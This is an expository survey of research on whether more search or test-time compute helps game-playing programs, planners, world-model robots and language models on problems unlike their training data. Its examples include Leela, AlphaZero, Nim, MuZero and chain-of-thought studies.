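Plaskett's puzzle is a chess problem that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970. It became famous in 1987, when several grandmasters at a tournament failed to solve it. In a corrected version, White can force mate in 15 moves. The solution starts with a knight check, and two moves later White gives up that knight despite already having fewer pieces, which looks terrible until the mate appears.

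*Chess AI* reports that Leela searched 60 million nodes without finding the mate. The policy gave the winning first move a prior of 7.4% and another knight move 15.8%. Leela spent 92.5% of its search on that other move and 7.4% on the winning one, whose chance of winning it estimated at 4.9%. When the experimenters played the winning first move for it, Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes.

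These figures suggest that Leela was fairly close to a solution. It had spent about 4.4 million nodes on the winning move, and at the same rate it would have reached 5.5 million after about 74 million nodes in total. But for 60 million nodes, its estimates did not reflect this progress.

Stockfish searches more systematically, examining all lines to a gradually increasing depth. It cuts short the unpromising ones but relaxes these cuts as the depth grows. It found the mate after 24 minutes on an ordinary computer processor. When both programs started from the position after the first move, Stockfish needed around 500 million nodes, about 90 times as many as Leela. Leela's networks greatly reduce the search needed after the correct first move, but they also steered the search away from that move.

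### Positions that look the same however far the search goes

In some positions the value network's error persists no matter how far ahead the search looks. The physicist Roger Penrose proposed an example in which Black has far more pieces, but a locked wall of pawns keeps them from breaking through. White can draw by moving the king back and forth. Chess players call this kind of defence a fortress.

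Zahavy and colleagues ran AlphaZero with two amounts of search on two kinds of test. In the first, it had to judge whether each of 53 positions they had assembled (Penrose positions, fortresses and variations on them) was a win, a draw or a loss. In the second, it had to find the right moves in sets of puzzles.

| Positions | Solved with 1 million simulations | Solved with 100 million simulations |
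|---|---|---|
| Hard puzzles from online games | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| Positions that enthusiasts had collected because chess programs found them hard | 32.4% | 66.0% |
| Penrose positions and fortresses | 40.9% | 45.3% |

A hundredfold increase in search doubled the success rate on the enthusiasts' positions but barely changed it on the Penrose set. This is probably because a fortress looks much the same 30 moves later. Black still has the extra pieces and the pawns still block the way, so the value network makes the same mistake at the edge of the tree as at the start. The game is a draw once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, but few lines in the search tree are that long. In Penrose's original position, which is a draw, the value network of a less thoroughly trained AlphaZero predicted a win for White, and after a search of a million simulations the program predicted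 a loss.

Training on the positions worked much better than searching them. The less thoroughly trained version solved 3.6% of the Penrose set, but it solved 96.2% when Zahavy and colleagues started half of its self-play games from the test puzzles, without giving it the solutions. In another test, it trained on 36 of the 53 positions, picked at random, and solved 15 of the other 17. But it solved only two when the 17 test positions were Penrose's original puzzle and its variations, and none of these had been in training. The network could learn to recognise a particular fortress, but this hardly helped it with a different one.

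Using several different players also helped a little. Zahavy and colleagues trained ten versions of AlphaZero to play in different styles, had each one search every puzzle, and chose one answer with a rule based on the players' value estimates. At 100 million simulations, this solved 49.7% of the Penrose set and 77.6% of the enthusiasts' positions. Always choosing a player with the right answer, when there was one, would have raised those figures to 54.7% and 84.2%, so the rule sometimes passed over a solution that one of the players had found.

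### Nim and the problem of parity

Nim is a two-player game played with piles of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A short calculation gives perfect play. The player writes the size of each pile in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making a move that leaves every count even.

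For piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the binary forms are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0101 and 1001. From left to right, the columns contain 1, 2, 1 and 5 ones. The only winning move is to take seven counters from the pile of nine. That pile then holds 2, or 0010, and the counts become 0, 2, 2 and 4.

Neural networks have trouble learning parity (whether a count is odd or even) because partial information gives no clue to the answer. In Nim, if one pile is hidden, you can't reliably tell who is winning from the others. In chess or Go, seeing half the board usually gives you at least a hint.

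Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim with five, six and seven piles. By the end of training, the value network correctly classified positions as winning or losing about 90% of the time with five piles, just over 60% with six and about 50%, or chance, with seven. They then had the program search individual positions for up to 4.2 million simulations.

In the five-pile position above, the policy gave a prior of 97.4% to taking eight counters, which loses. The value network correctly rated the result as terrible, but the search still didn't find the winning move. The visit shares that Zhou and Riis report imply that the winning move got one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in 4.2 million. The move's small prior can't fully explain this, because the search tried the move early. The move must have scored poorly on that first visit, or the search would have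 returned to it sooner. The five-pile game has only 3,840 positions, so a program that worked backwards from the end and stored each exact result could have solved it with a tiny fraction of the effort.

In a six-pile position, search eventually corrected the policy. The value network at first gave a losing move an 81% chance of winning, and the winning move had only three visits after 1,024 simulations. The winning move had more than half of all visits by 65,536 simulations and 99% by 4.2 million. It removes a whole pile of ten, leaving only 16 counters, which may have helped the search reach the end of the game and get exact results from the rules.

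With seven piles, the networks gave the search almost no guidance. In the starting position, the prior was almost uniform and every value estimate was close to zero, which means even chances. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the winning moves had each received only about 1% of the visits. A few moves later, many piles remained and the value network's estimates were still no better than guesses.

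Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments to check whether parity was the cause. In one, they replaced the networks with tables that store a separate entry for each position. In five-pile Nim, the table's policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. In the other, they removed the need for parity by changing the rules so that each player owned certain piles. The original networks then learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. Their networks were small, and they note that other designs might suit Nim better, so the exact point at which learning broke down may not apply to larger systems.

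### Chess with the pieces shuffled

Chess960 is a milder change. The pieces behind the pawns start in a random order, but the game is otherwise nearly the same as ordinary chess. Memorized openings are useless, but most general principles still apply.

Networks that play without search are weaker in Chess960. One of Ruoss and colleagues' smaller networks, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in ordinary fast chess on Lichess and 1539 against other programs in Chess960. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million parameters in a similar way and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960. It was 115 Elo points ahead of Stockfish level 2 in ordinary chess and 124 behind it in Chess960.

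In Chess960, 99.4% of the network's moves were still legal, but it lost the ability to pick good ones. On Lichess, where it played both people and programs, its ratings were almost the same in the two games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so both they and the network play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games. The comparison is rough because Lichess rates the two games separately, but the tournament results support the same explanation.

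In Horde, a stranger variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, the network came last, even though it often made sensible captures. These tests show that a policy loses more strength than a search program when the game changes. Neither study added search to the network, so we don't know how much strength it would recover.

### Planning problems larger than those in training

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, did compare the same network with and without search. They trained it on small planning problems, such as restacking blocks or moving goods between places, and tested it on much larger ones. For each possible action a in a state s, the network produces an estimate Q(s, a) of minus the number of steps to the goal. The policy alone simply takes the action with the highest Q in the current state. The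 search, called weighted A*, keeps a list of untried actions from everywhere in its tree and always takes the one with the highest

g(s) + 2 · Q(s, a),

where g(s) is minus the number of steps taken so far.

| Test problems | Compared with training | Solved by the policy alone | Solved with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Much larger | 100% | 79% |
| Spanner | Much larger | 100% | 27% |
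| Transport | Much larger | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | Much larger | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban, competition levels | Much larger | 14% | 32% |
| Sokoban, 10 × 10 levels | Same size | 68% | 100% |
| PushWorld, level 0 | Same kind | 47% | 100% |
| PushWorld, level 1 | Harder, with more varied shapes | 8% | 76% |

In Blocksworld, the policy solved every test problem without search, including one with 488 blocks, although every training problem had fewer than 30. Adding search worsened the results, as it did for eight of the ten kinds of problem in the set of much larger problems.

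Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons. Large problems have so many actions that the search can easily get lost, and the network is better at ranking actions within one state than at comparing different states. Suppose that on large problems every estimate in state s is off by the same amount b(s). The policy still picks the right action, because adding b(s) to every option doesn't change their order. The search, however, compares actions from different states. If the network's estimates for one state are ten steps too optimistic, every action there gains 20 points in the list, and the search may keep returning to that state.

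Such detours matter because the search is limited to 10,000 expansions. The example solution to the longest Blocksworld problem has 1,786 steps, so to find a plan of that length the search must average fewer than six expansions per step, while the policy needs only one. Raising the limit might reduce some of the damage.

In PushWorld, a puzzle about pushing objects of different shapes, search rescued the policy on puzzles that differed in kind from those it trained on. The network trained on randomly generated level 0 puzzles and was tested on level 1 puzzles, which are harder and designed by hand. The policy alone solved five of the 63 usable level 1 puzzles, and with search it solved 48. These puzzles are much smaller than the large planning problems, and the search was allowed ten times as many expansions, 100,000. The solved puzzles took about 3,800 expansions on average, so the learned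 estimates were still good enough to guide the search.

On some problems, search without learned estimates did even better. LAMA, the general-purpose planner, computes its estimates from each problem's description. It solved all the satellite-scheduling problems and 79% of the planetary-rover problems. The network with search solved 33% and 11%, respectively, partly because its design can't distinguish some situations that matter in these domains.

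### How far ahead the estimates become right

A low prior delays a search, but in most of these failures the prior wasn't very low. In a game between Leela and Stockfish 12, White could force mate in five. The winning first move had a prior of 16.5%, almost the same as the 16.0% for the queen move in Leela's mate in two. Leela found the mate in two after 15 nodes but missed the mate in five after more than a million. Zhou and Riis note that a traditional chess program would find the mate in five almost instantly.

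The value estimates explain the difference better. In the shorter mate, the value network already rated the winning move higher after one visit. In the longer one, it gave White a 63.5% chance after the winning move and 64.5% after the policy's top choice, so early visits did not steer the search toward the winning move. The outcome depends on how far the search must go before the value network or the rules of the game give a correct score. In the positions that Leela quickly corrected, this took one or two moves. KataGo has to search almost to the capture of its ring, Leela had to find all 15 moves of Plaskett's mate, and in a fortress the score may stay wrong until the 50-move rule ends the game.

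## What happens when the search relies on a learned model of the world?

The chess, Go and puzzle programs in the previous section searched with exact rules. A robot reaching for a mug has no such rules, so to search it needs a world model, which is a learned predictor of what actions lead to. The world model also has a training regime, so it may fail on the same unfamiliar inputs as the policy. The search then compares actions using wrong predictions of their consequences.

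### How MuZero plans without the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns three functions:

- s⁰ = h(observations) turns recent observations, such as the screen images of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
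- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives the prior and the value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board.

MuZero's tree search works much like AlphaZero's, except that the learned model g supplies each new position. MuZero uses the real list of legal moves only at the root. Deeper in the tree, nothing blocks an illegal move or stops the search at the end of the game, so MuZero depends on its networks having learned to handle both.

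In training, MuZero takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions it took through g for five steps, and adjusts all three functions together. This brings the predicted rewards closer to the real ones, the values closer to what happened later in the game, and the priors closer to the search's visit shares. The hidden state does not have to resemble the real board or screen, so the model can ignore irrelevant detail. However, training checks the model's predictions only along sequences of actions that the program took.

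In the games it trained on, MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set records for average score across 57 Atari video games. It trained on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but when given up to 10 seconds, it still played as well with its learned model as AlphaZero did with the exact rules. In Atari, extra search helped much less, and the gains stopped at around 100 visits per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attributed this to a less accurate model.

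### How small errors grow with depth

A search that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction back into the model as the starting point for the next. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an estimate of how far the result can drift. If each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the existing error by at most L, then after H steps the error can reach

ε · (Lᴴ − 1) / (L − 1).

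If a model misplaces an object by 1 millimetre per step and L is 1.2, the error can reach 7 millimetres after five steps, 26 after ten and 187 after twenty. If L were 1, the error would reach only 20 millimetres after twenty steps, and if L were below 1, it would level off. A model can therefore do very well on one-step tests and still be too inaccurate for a twenty-step plan.

The model's error per step also varies from one state to another. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that errors build up particularly when the predicted path leaves the training data. Search can make this worse because it picks the plan with the best predicted result, which favours plans whose predictions are too optimistic. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including planning only a short way ahead, training several models and checking where their predictions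 differ, and returning often to real observations. Planning only a short way ahead, however, leaves later consequences out of the search.

### MuZero outside its training regime

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched off parts of MuZero to find out what search contributes. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a simplified maze game called Minipacman, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and three simulated control problems, such as making a humanoid stand up. The table gives the median score on a scale where 0 is an untrained network and 100 is the full MuZero program.

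| Where MuZero used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7 |
| Computing what the policy should learn | 68.5 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both of these, and choosing actions when tested | 100 |

Search was most useful for training the policy. At test time, it helped much only in Go and Acrobot, a control problem about swinging up a jointed pendulum. In a further test without Go, search raised scores by 7.4 points over the policy alone, but increasing it to 625 visits per move made the median score 4.7 points lower than with the normal amount of search.

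Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on mazes of a different kind. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 visits, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Searching with the real game instead gave somewhat larger gains, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. Scores still levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, because the policy and value network were still wrong. They concluded that search at evaluation only slightly improves performance in new situations, and only if the model is highly accurate.

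*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) compared MuZero with a similar program that had no planning, training both on 500 levels of each of 16 video games. MuZero scored higher on unseen levels, but it had also used search during training, so the result doesn't show that searching on the unseen levels helped. Planning helped less when a robot arm had to do entirely new tasks.

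He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation for the weak gains in *What model does MuZero learn?*. They trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks (balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout) and compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The error grew with the length of the sequence, even when the agent followed its usual behaviour, and was larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. A search that uses such a model can therefore try a better plan without identifying it as better.

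He and colleagues next gave the search a uniform prior, so that it no longer favoured the policy's moves. To isolate the model, they also replaced the value network with random play inside the model. Search with the uniform prior failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout, and in the pole task it did much worse than the same search with the real simulator. With the policy's own prior, searching the learned model beat the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks but not in Breakout. The policy's prior keeps the search near actions that the agent often took in training, where the model is most accurate.

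This creates a problem for falling back to search. Mixing a uniform policy into the prior protects against a bad policy and has little downside when the search uses exact rules, but with a learned model it steers the search towards the actions whose consequences the model predicts least accurately.

### Correcting the model during an episode

A robot can check its world model after each action by comparing the model's prediction with what happened. The AdaJEPA method uses this feedback for test-time training, which means updating a model's weights on the problem at hand. After every short stretch of actions, AdaJEPA adjusts the world model to reduce its error on the latest observations, and it restores the original weights at the start of the next episode. Two papers from November 2026 examine what these updates correct.

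The main test is PushObj, a simulated task in which a pusher has to move an object into a target position. The model is trained on four object shapes and tested on those and three new ones. The planner samples many sequences of actions, predicts the state that each leads to, and samples again around the sequences whose predicted states are closest to the goal. After several rounds, it carries out the first part of the resulting plan.

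Let z(a) be the state that a sequence a really leads to, and write the prediction as z(a) + b + d(a). The error b is the same for every sequence, while d(a) differs between them. If g is the goal, the predicted distance to it is

‖z(a) + b + d(a) − g‖ = ‖z(a) + d(a) − (g − b)‖.

A shared error b therefore has the same effect as replacing the goal g with g − b. If the model predicts every outcome 3 centimetres too far to the left, the planner will favour actions that leave the object 3 centimetres to the right of the target.

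Zou, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *GOALPOST*, tested AdaJEPA on four shapes, two of them new. It raised success from 34.1% to 59.6%, adding about 33 points on shapes from training but only about 18 on new ones. They then measured the average change that adaptation made to the predictions and added only this shared shift to the original model, which recovered 94% of the overall gain. Removing the shift from the adapted model left no detectable gain. A random shift of the same size didn't help, and reversing the shift reduced success by 10.7 points. Adaptation therefore mostly redirects the planner and does little to improve the model's comparisons between actions.

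Extra search helped less than this correction. Without adaptation, success rose from 23% with 3 rounds of sampling to 41% with 30, and further rounds didn't help. With the shift, 3 rounds did 4.8 points better than 30 rounds without it. The shift doesn't always explain the whole gain, though. Zou and colleagues studied 32 settings, covering three world models, in which adaptation gained at least 5 points. Adding the shift helped in all 32, but removing it clearly eliminated most of the gain in only 18.

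In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar figure, with the shared shift recovering 91% of the gain. Errors that differ between actions took much longer to correct, probably because each episode shows the result of only one action in each state. On one new shape, a component that kept learning across episodes had reduced these errors by only 1% after 10 episodes and 18% after 100. The shared error, in contrast, changes so much between episodes that reusing the previous episode's shift did worse than no correction.

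Niu and colleagues therefore combined a fast learner that resets after each episode with a slow one that keeps what it learns. On the three new shapes, the original model succeeded 31.3% of the time, AdaJEPA 52.9% and the combination 70.7%. But the slow learner trained on each shape over 150 episodes, so the shape was already familiar in most of them. When a system first encounters something unfamiliar, only the fast learner can correct its model.

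### Choosing among predicted futures

A world action model takes camera images and an instruction, and produces a short sequence of robot actions and a prediction of what the cameras will see. A robot can sample several of these pairs, score them using the predicted images, and carry out the actions from the best one, which is a form of best-of-n. Studies from 2026 report conflicting results on whether this helps, even with the same model (Cosmos Policy) in the same simulated kitchens (RoboCasa).

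In *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew eight candidate actions at each of 263 moments in recorded episodes. They restored the simulator to that moment, carried out each candidate in turn, and let the same policy finish the task. Choosing by the model's own value estimate succeeded 1.66 percentage points less often than choosing at random. In 82% of cases, all eight candidates led to the same outcome, so no selection method could have changed the result.

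In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) drew 16 candidates at each of 48 decisions. Random choice succeeded 68.9% of the time. Picking the best candidate after running all 16 raised this to 79.2%, but a real robot can't try them all first. The selectors a robot could use did no better than random choice. The model's value estimate and a vision-language model that judged progress each succeeded 66.7% of the time, and a measure of image similarity succeeded 68.8%. The candidates differed in outcome at only six decisions, and the value estimate picked a failing candidate at all six. Random choice would have succeeded at about one of them, so this is too little data to show that the value estimate is worse than chance.

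Other selectors did help. In *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification*, Zhao, Cho and colleagues (2026) checked whether the predicted images from two cameras fit a single three-dimensional scene. With eight candidates, this raised Cosmos Policy's success rate in RoboCasa from 66.3% to 68.4%. A gated version drew extra candidates only when the first one's actions didn't match the motion in its predicted images. This happened at about 26% of decisions, and the gated version kept about three quarters of the gain.

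Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, rated each candidate by adding three scores: whether its actions are smooth and within the robot's limits, whether they match the predicted motion, and how much progress the predicted images show. With four candidates, success on RoboLab, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, rose from 6% to 24%, but that is only 12 successes in 50 episodes compared with 3. In a larger test of 2,000 episodes with another model, success rose from 75.1% to 78.3%. Episodes took about three and a half times as long.

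### Why the results differ

The choice of selector explains much of the disagreement. The studies agree fairly well on Cosmos Policy's own value estimate. Zhao and colleagues measured 66.1% with it and 66.3% without. Yuan and colleagues, using it at every decision with four candidates, measured 66.8% with it and 65.9% without, a difference well within the noise. The successful selectors used separately trained models of geometry or task progress. Using a separate model doesn't guarantee an improvement, since the vision-language model didn't help. Even a good selector can choose a candidate because of a spurious score when there are many candidates. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the share of such choices rose from 7% with two candidates to 32% with sixteen.

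The accuracy of the world model limits every selector. In an example from Ahmed and colleagues, the predicted banana stays by the robot's gripper while the real one slides away. A selector that relied only on the predicted images would approve that grasp. Yuan and colleagues couldn't determine whether their selectors had missed signs of success or the predictions contained none.

The measured benefit also depends on how a study measures success. Choosing candidates in hindsight gained about 10 points in Yuan and colleagues' test but only 1.4 in Liu and colleagues', with a margin of error that included zero. Liu and colleagues ran every candidate twice so they could discount those that had succeeded by luck later in the episode. Without that correction, their figure was 7.1 points, close to the 8.1 that Yuan and colleagues found with eight candidates. Much of the apparent room for improvement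 may therefore be luck. However, both tests changed only one decision per episode, and a selector that acts at every decision could accumulate small advantages.

Liu and colleagues also found that RoboCasa's software sometimes gave the robot corrupted camera images without reporting an error. This affected 0.67% of episodes when the policy acted directly, but up to 65% in a setup that ran the world model separately to plan. In 200 paired episodes, fixing the fault turned three failures into successes and no successes into failures, so the fault can make planning look worse than it is. It doesn't explain the poor result for the value estimate, which Liu and colleagues measured on clean images. It probably didn't affect Zhao and colleagues' gains either, since it appeared in none of 40 episodes that only drew extra candidates.

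## Do language models solve unfamiliar problems by computing longer?

Language models sometimes solve unfamiliar problems by computing longer, mainly when the parts of the problem are familiar and the model can check its own attempts. When the model lacks the knowledge or skill it needs, longer reasoning often fails to improve accuracy and on some tasks lowers it. A language model that reasons in words is much like a robot that plans with a learned world model, because the network that proposes each step also predicts its consequences. Further training on the problem itself can help in cases where more reasoning does not.

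### Longer reasoning and more samples

Test-time compute takes two main forms. In the parallel form, the model answers the same question many times, and a rule such as a majority vote combines the answers. In the sequential form, the model writes one long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, detect a mistake and start again before answering. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) describes the sequential form as dominant.

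Parallel attempts are independent, so the earlier formula for repeated sampling applies to them. In a long chain of thought, each attempt is conditioned on the earlier ones. This helps if the model adjusts an attempt that came close, but it can also make the model repeat an early mistake.

A reasoning trace is a looser kind of search than KataGo's tree search, because the network generates candidate answers, evaluates them and determines when to stop, all by writing text. It works as a search only to the extent that the model writes down real alternatives and usually evaluates them correctly. Otherwise, the model is just running the same policy for more steps.

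### Searching inside a single trace

*e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the favourable case, in which a single trace works like repeated sampling. If a model makes up to k independent attempts that each fail with probability p, and it always recognises a correct answer, the whole trace fails with probability pᵏ. With p at 0.9, ten attempts reduce the failure rate to 35% and fifty reduce it to 0.5%. These gains depend on how accurately the model checks its answers. At the same p, if it accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten, 47% of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many attempts it makes. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all, only a better first guess will help.

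Longer reasoning should help most on tasks where the model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Setlur and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In the Countdown game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and solutions are hard to find but easy to check. After training with limits of 500 to 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the model kept solving more problems as the limit rose to 8 or 16 times that length. When multiplying long numbers without a calculator, the same model seldom checked its work, and 16 times as much compute raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. After Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned it on worked multiplications that included checks of the intermediate results, longer reasoning helped in multiplication too.

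The training method affects whether a model learns to use its time this way. When a trace fails in reinforcement learning, training lowers the probability of what the model wrote, including its decision to stop. Some of that probability moves to continuing, for instance with another check. When Setlur and colleagues left failed traces out of training, the number of checks stopped growing.

The length limit during training also matters. A model trained on easy mathematics problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens learned to finish early and gained nothing when the limit at test time rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Training with a limit of 8,000 worked much better. With this limit, training on only easy problems surprisingly gave the best results on hard competition problems when the model was allowed 32,000 tokens at test time. Hard problems needed more than 8,000 tokens, so including them in the training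 penalised the long attempts that might have solved them.

The final recipe trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. Accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 22.2% to 24.7% on another competition. The model's accuracy kept rising with token limits up to 32,000, twice the training limit, while most of the other open models in the comparison gained almost nothing beyond 16,000.

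If each model gets 32 attempts at a problem and one success is enough, the advantage over the original model shrinks to 2.0 and 1.2 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from more reliably finding solutions that the original model could already find. The competitions also resemble the training problems, so the result shows that a model can learn to use extra time, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar subjects.

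### Repeating a learned step without checking it

A model can also reason for longer by repeating the same learned step. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2025) analyses a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt contains n examples of an input vector x and a number y = ⟨w, x⟩, a weighted sum of the components of x. The model, a simplified one-layer version of the transformer networks behind language models, has to estimate the weights w, which differ from prompt to prompt. In training, it does this in one pass. At test time, it adds its estimate to the prompt, reads everything again and produces a new estimate, repeating this process k times.

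Javanmard and colleagues prove that the trained network makes the update

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ − Γ⁻¹ Σ̂ (wᵢ − w).

The matrix Σ̂ describes how much the inputs in the prompt vary in each direction. The product Σ̂(wᵢ − w) is the slope of the squared prediction error at the current estimate, and the network can work it out from the examples without being told w. Newton's method, a standard way of minimizing a function, divides the slope by the curvature. Here the curvature is Σ̂ itself, so an exact Newton step would reach w immediately. The network divides by a matrix that it learned in training instead:

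Γ = (1 + 1/n)Λ + (tr Λ / n) I,

where Λ describes the variation of the training inputs, tr Λ is their total variance and I is the identity matrix. The result is an approximate Newton step, with a length that suits the training inputs.

Now take a single direction, and assume that the update treats it separately from the others. Let λ be the variance of the test inputs in that direction, γ the scale that the network learned for it, and eᵢ the error of the estimate after i steps. Subtracting w from both sides of the update gives

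eᵢ₊₁ = (1 − λ/γ) eᵢ.

Each step thus multiplies the error by the same factor, so the ratio λ/γ determines what longer reasoning does.

| λ/γ | Factor per step | Error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | One ten-billionth of the original |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 35% of the original |
| 3 | −2 | About 1,000 times the original |

The error shrinks with each step if the ratio is between 0 and 2 and grows if it is above 2. At a ratio of 0.9, the error falls tenfold per step. At 0.1, the steps are much too short, and a tenfold reduction takes about 22 of them. When the training prompts are long, γ is close to the variance of the training inputs, so a ratio of 3 means that the test inputs have about three times the variance of the training inputs in this direction. Each step is then three times too long and ends up on the other side of the answer, twice as far away as it started.

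Real problems involve many directions at once. Suppose nine have a ratio of 0.9, one has a ratio of 3, and each starts with a squared error of 1. The first step reduces the total from 10 to about 4.1, but the second raises it to about 16. A single neglected direction can therefore make longer reasoning harmful even when the first step helps. The trained network has no test to prevent this. If it checked each new estimate against the examples in the prompt and rejected any that fitted them worse than the last one, it would be doing a simple search.

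Javanmard and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with the one-layer network and with a larger transformer of 9.5 million parameters. More steps reduced the error on familiar inputs and increased it when training had neglected some directions. Longer prompts, which normally help, made this increase larger. The likely reason is that the last term in the formula for Γ shrinks as n grows, so the network takes larger steps in neglected directions.

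They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one of two unrelated skills, finding greatest common divisors or finding the roots of polynomials, and tested each version and the original on greatest common divisors. On answers with longer reasoning, the model trained on divisors scored 38.4%, the original 27.2% and the model trained on polynomials 20.8%. On answers with shorter reasoning, the polynomial model scored only about one percentage point below the original. This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the test did not compare short and long reasoning on the same question. Each model set its own reasoning length and probably wrote more on harder problems.

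### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar input

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar rule for full-sized models that face inputs designed to mislead them. The hypothesis is that extra compute makes a model more robust to such inputs if the inputs' components resemble the model's training data. The paper compares three models that answer questions about images, one with no training on misleading images, one with a little and one with a lot.

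On 200 ordinary images, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of all three models by about 10 to 12 points. On misleading versions of the same images, it added 6.5 points for the least robust model, 9.5 for the middle one and 11 for the most robust one. Only the last two gains met McDonald and colleagues' standard for statistical significance. Two much larger models without this kind of training gained 0.5 and 5 points. With so few images, the differences between these gains could partly be chance, but reasoning also tended to help more robust models more in several other experiments in the paper. One reasoning model, for example, benefited clearly from thousands of tokens of reasoning only after further training made its image-processing component more robust.

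OpenAI researchers had reported more general benefits in January 2025, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025). They gave the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini more time on inputs that someone had tampered with. On many tasks, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. The gains were clearest on tasks with an unambiguous right answer, such as arithmetic with a stated rule about which text to ignore. More reasoning did not always help when the rules were open to interpretation. These results are compatible with the hypothesis, since arithmetic and instructions are familiar to a language model even when the misleading text around them is not.

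But models can fail on new combinations of familiar operations. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained small language models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One replaces every letter with the letter 13 places further on in the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and to write out the intermediate result. On combinations from training, 100% of their outputs were fully correct. When the training data contained three of the four possible combinations and the test used the fourth, only 0.01% were. In that test, the models wrote the reasoning steps correctly but still gave the wrong final answer.

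Other small changes were just as damaging. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, often because they added or removed letters to make four. The results were similar for models from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and for two larger pretrained models fine-tuned on the same kind of data. However, models generally learned the new combination quickly when fine-tuned on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples showed it.

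Zhao, Tan and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. Their evidence supports the narrower conclusion that combining steps is itself a skill that a model has to learn in training. Training on three combinations does little to teach a model how to combine operations in general, whereas large language models are trained on a vast number of combinations of familiar steps. The experiment also didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so it leaves open whether more would have helped.

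### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find out when longer reasoning harms performance. The simplest task is to count the fruits, for example an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contains irrelevant statistics or program code. The answer is always two. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with irrelevant statistics and to about 80% with irrelevant code. The models tended to try to use everything in the prompt, and longer reasoning gave them more room to do so.

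They measured this in two ways. The first was to ask for different amounts of reasoning. The second was to draw five answers to each question and compare the shorter ones with the longer ones. The second method produced the most dramatic result, a fall from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek R1 with five distractions, but it is harder to interpret, since a model may write more because it is already confused. The first method largely avoids this problem, and it showed no such fall for R1. Claude Opus 4 got worse with longer reasoning under both methods.

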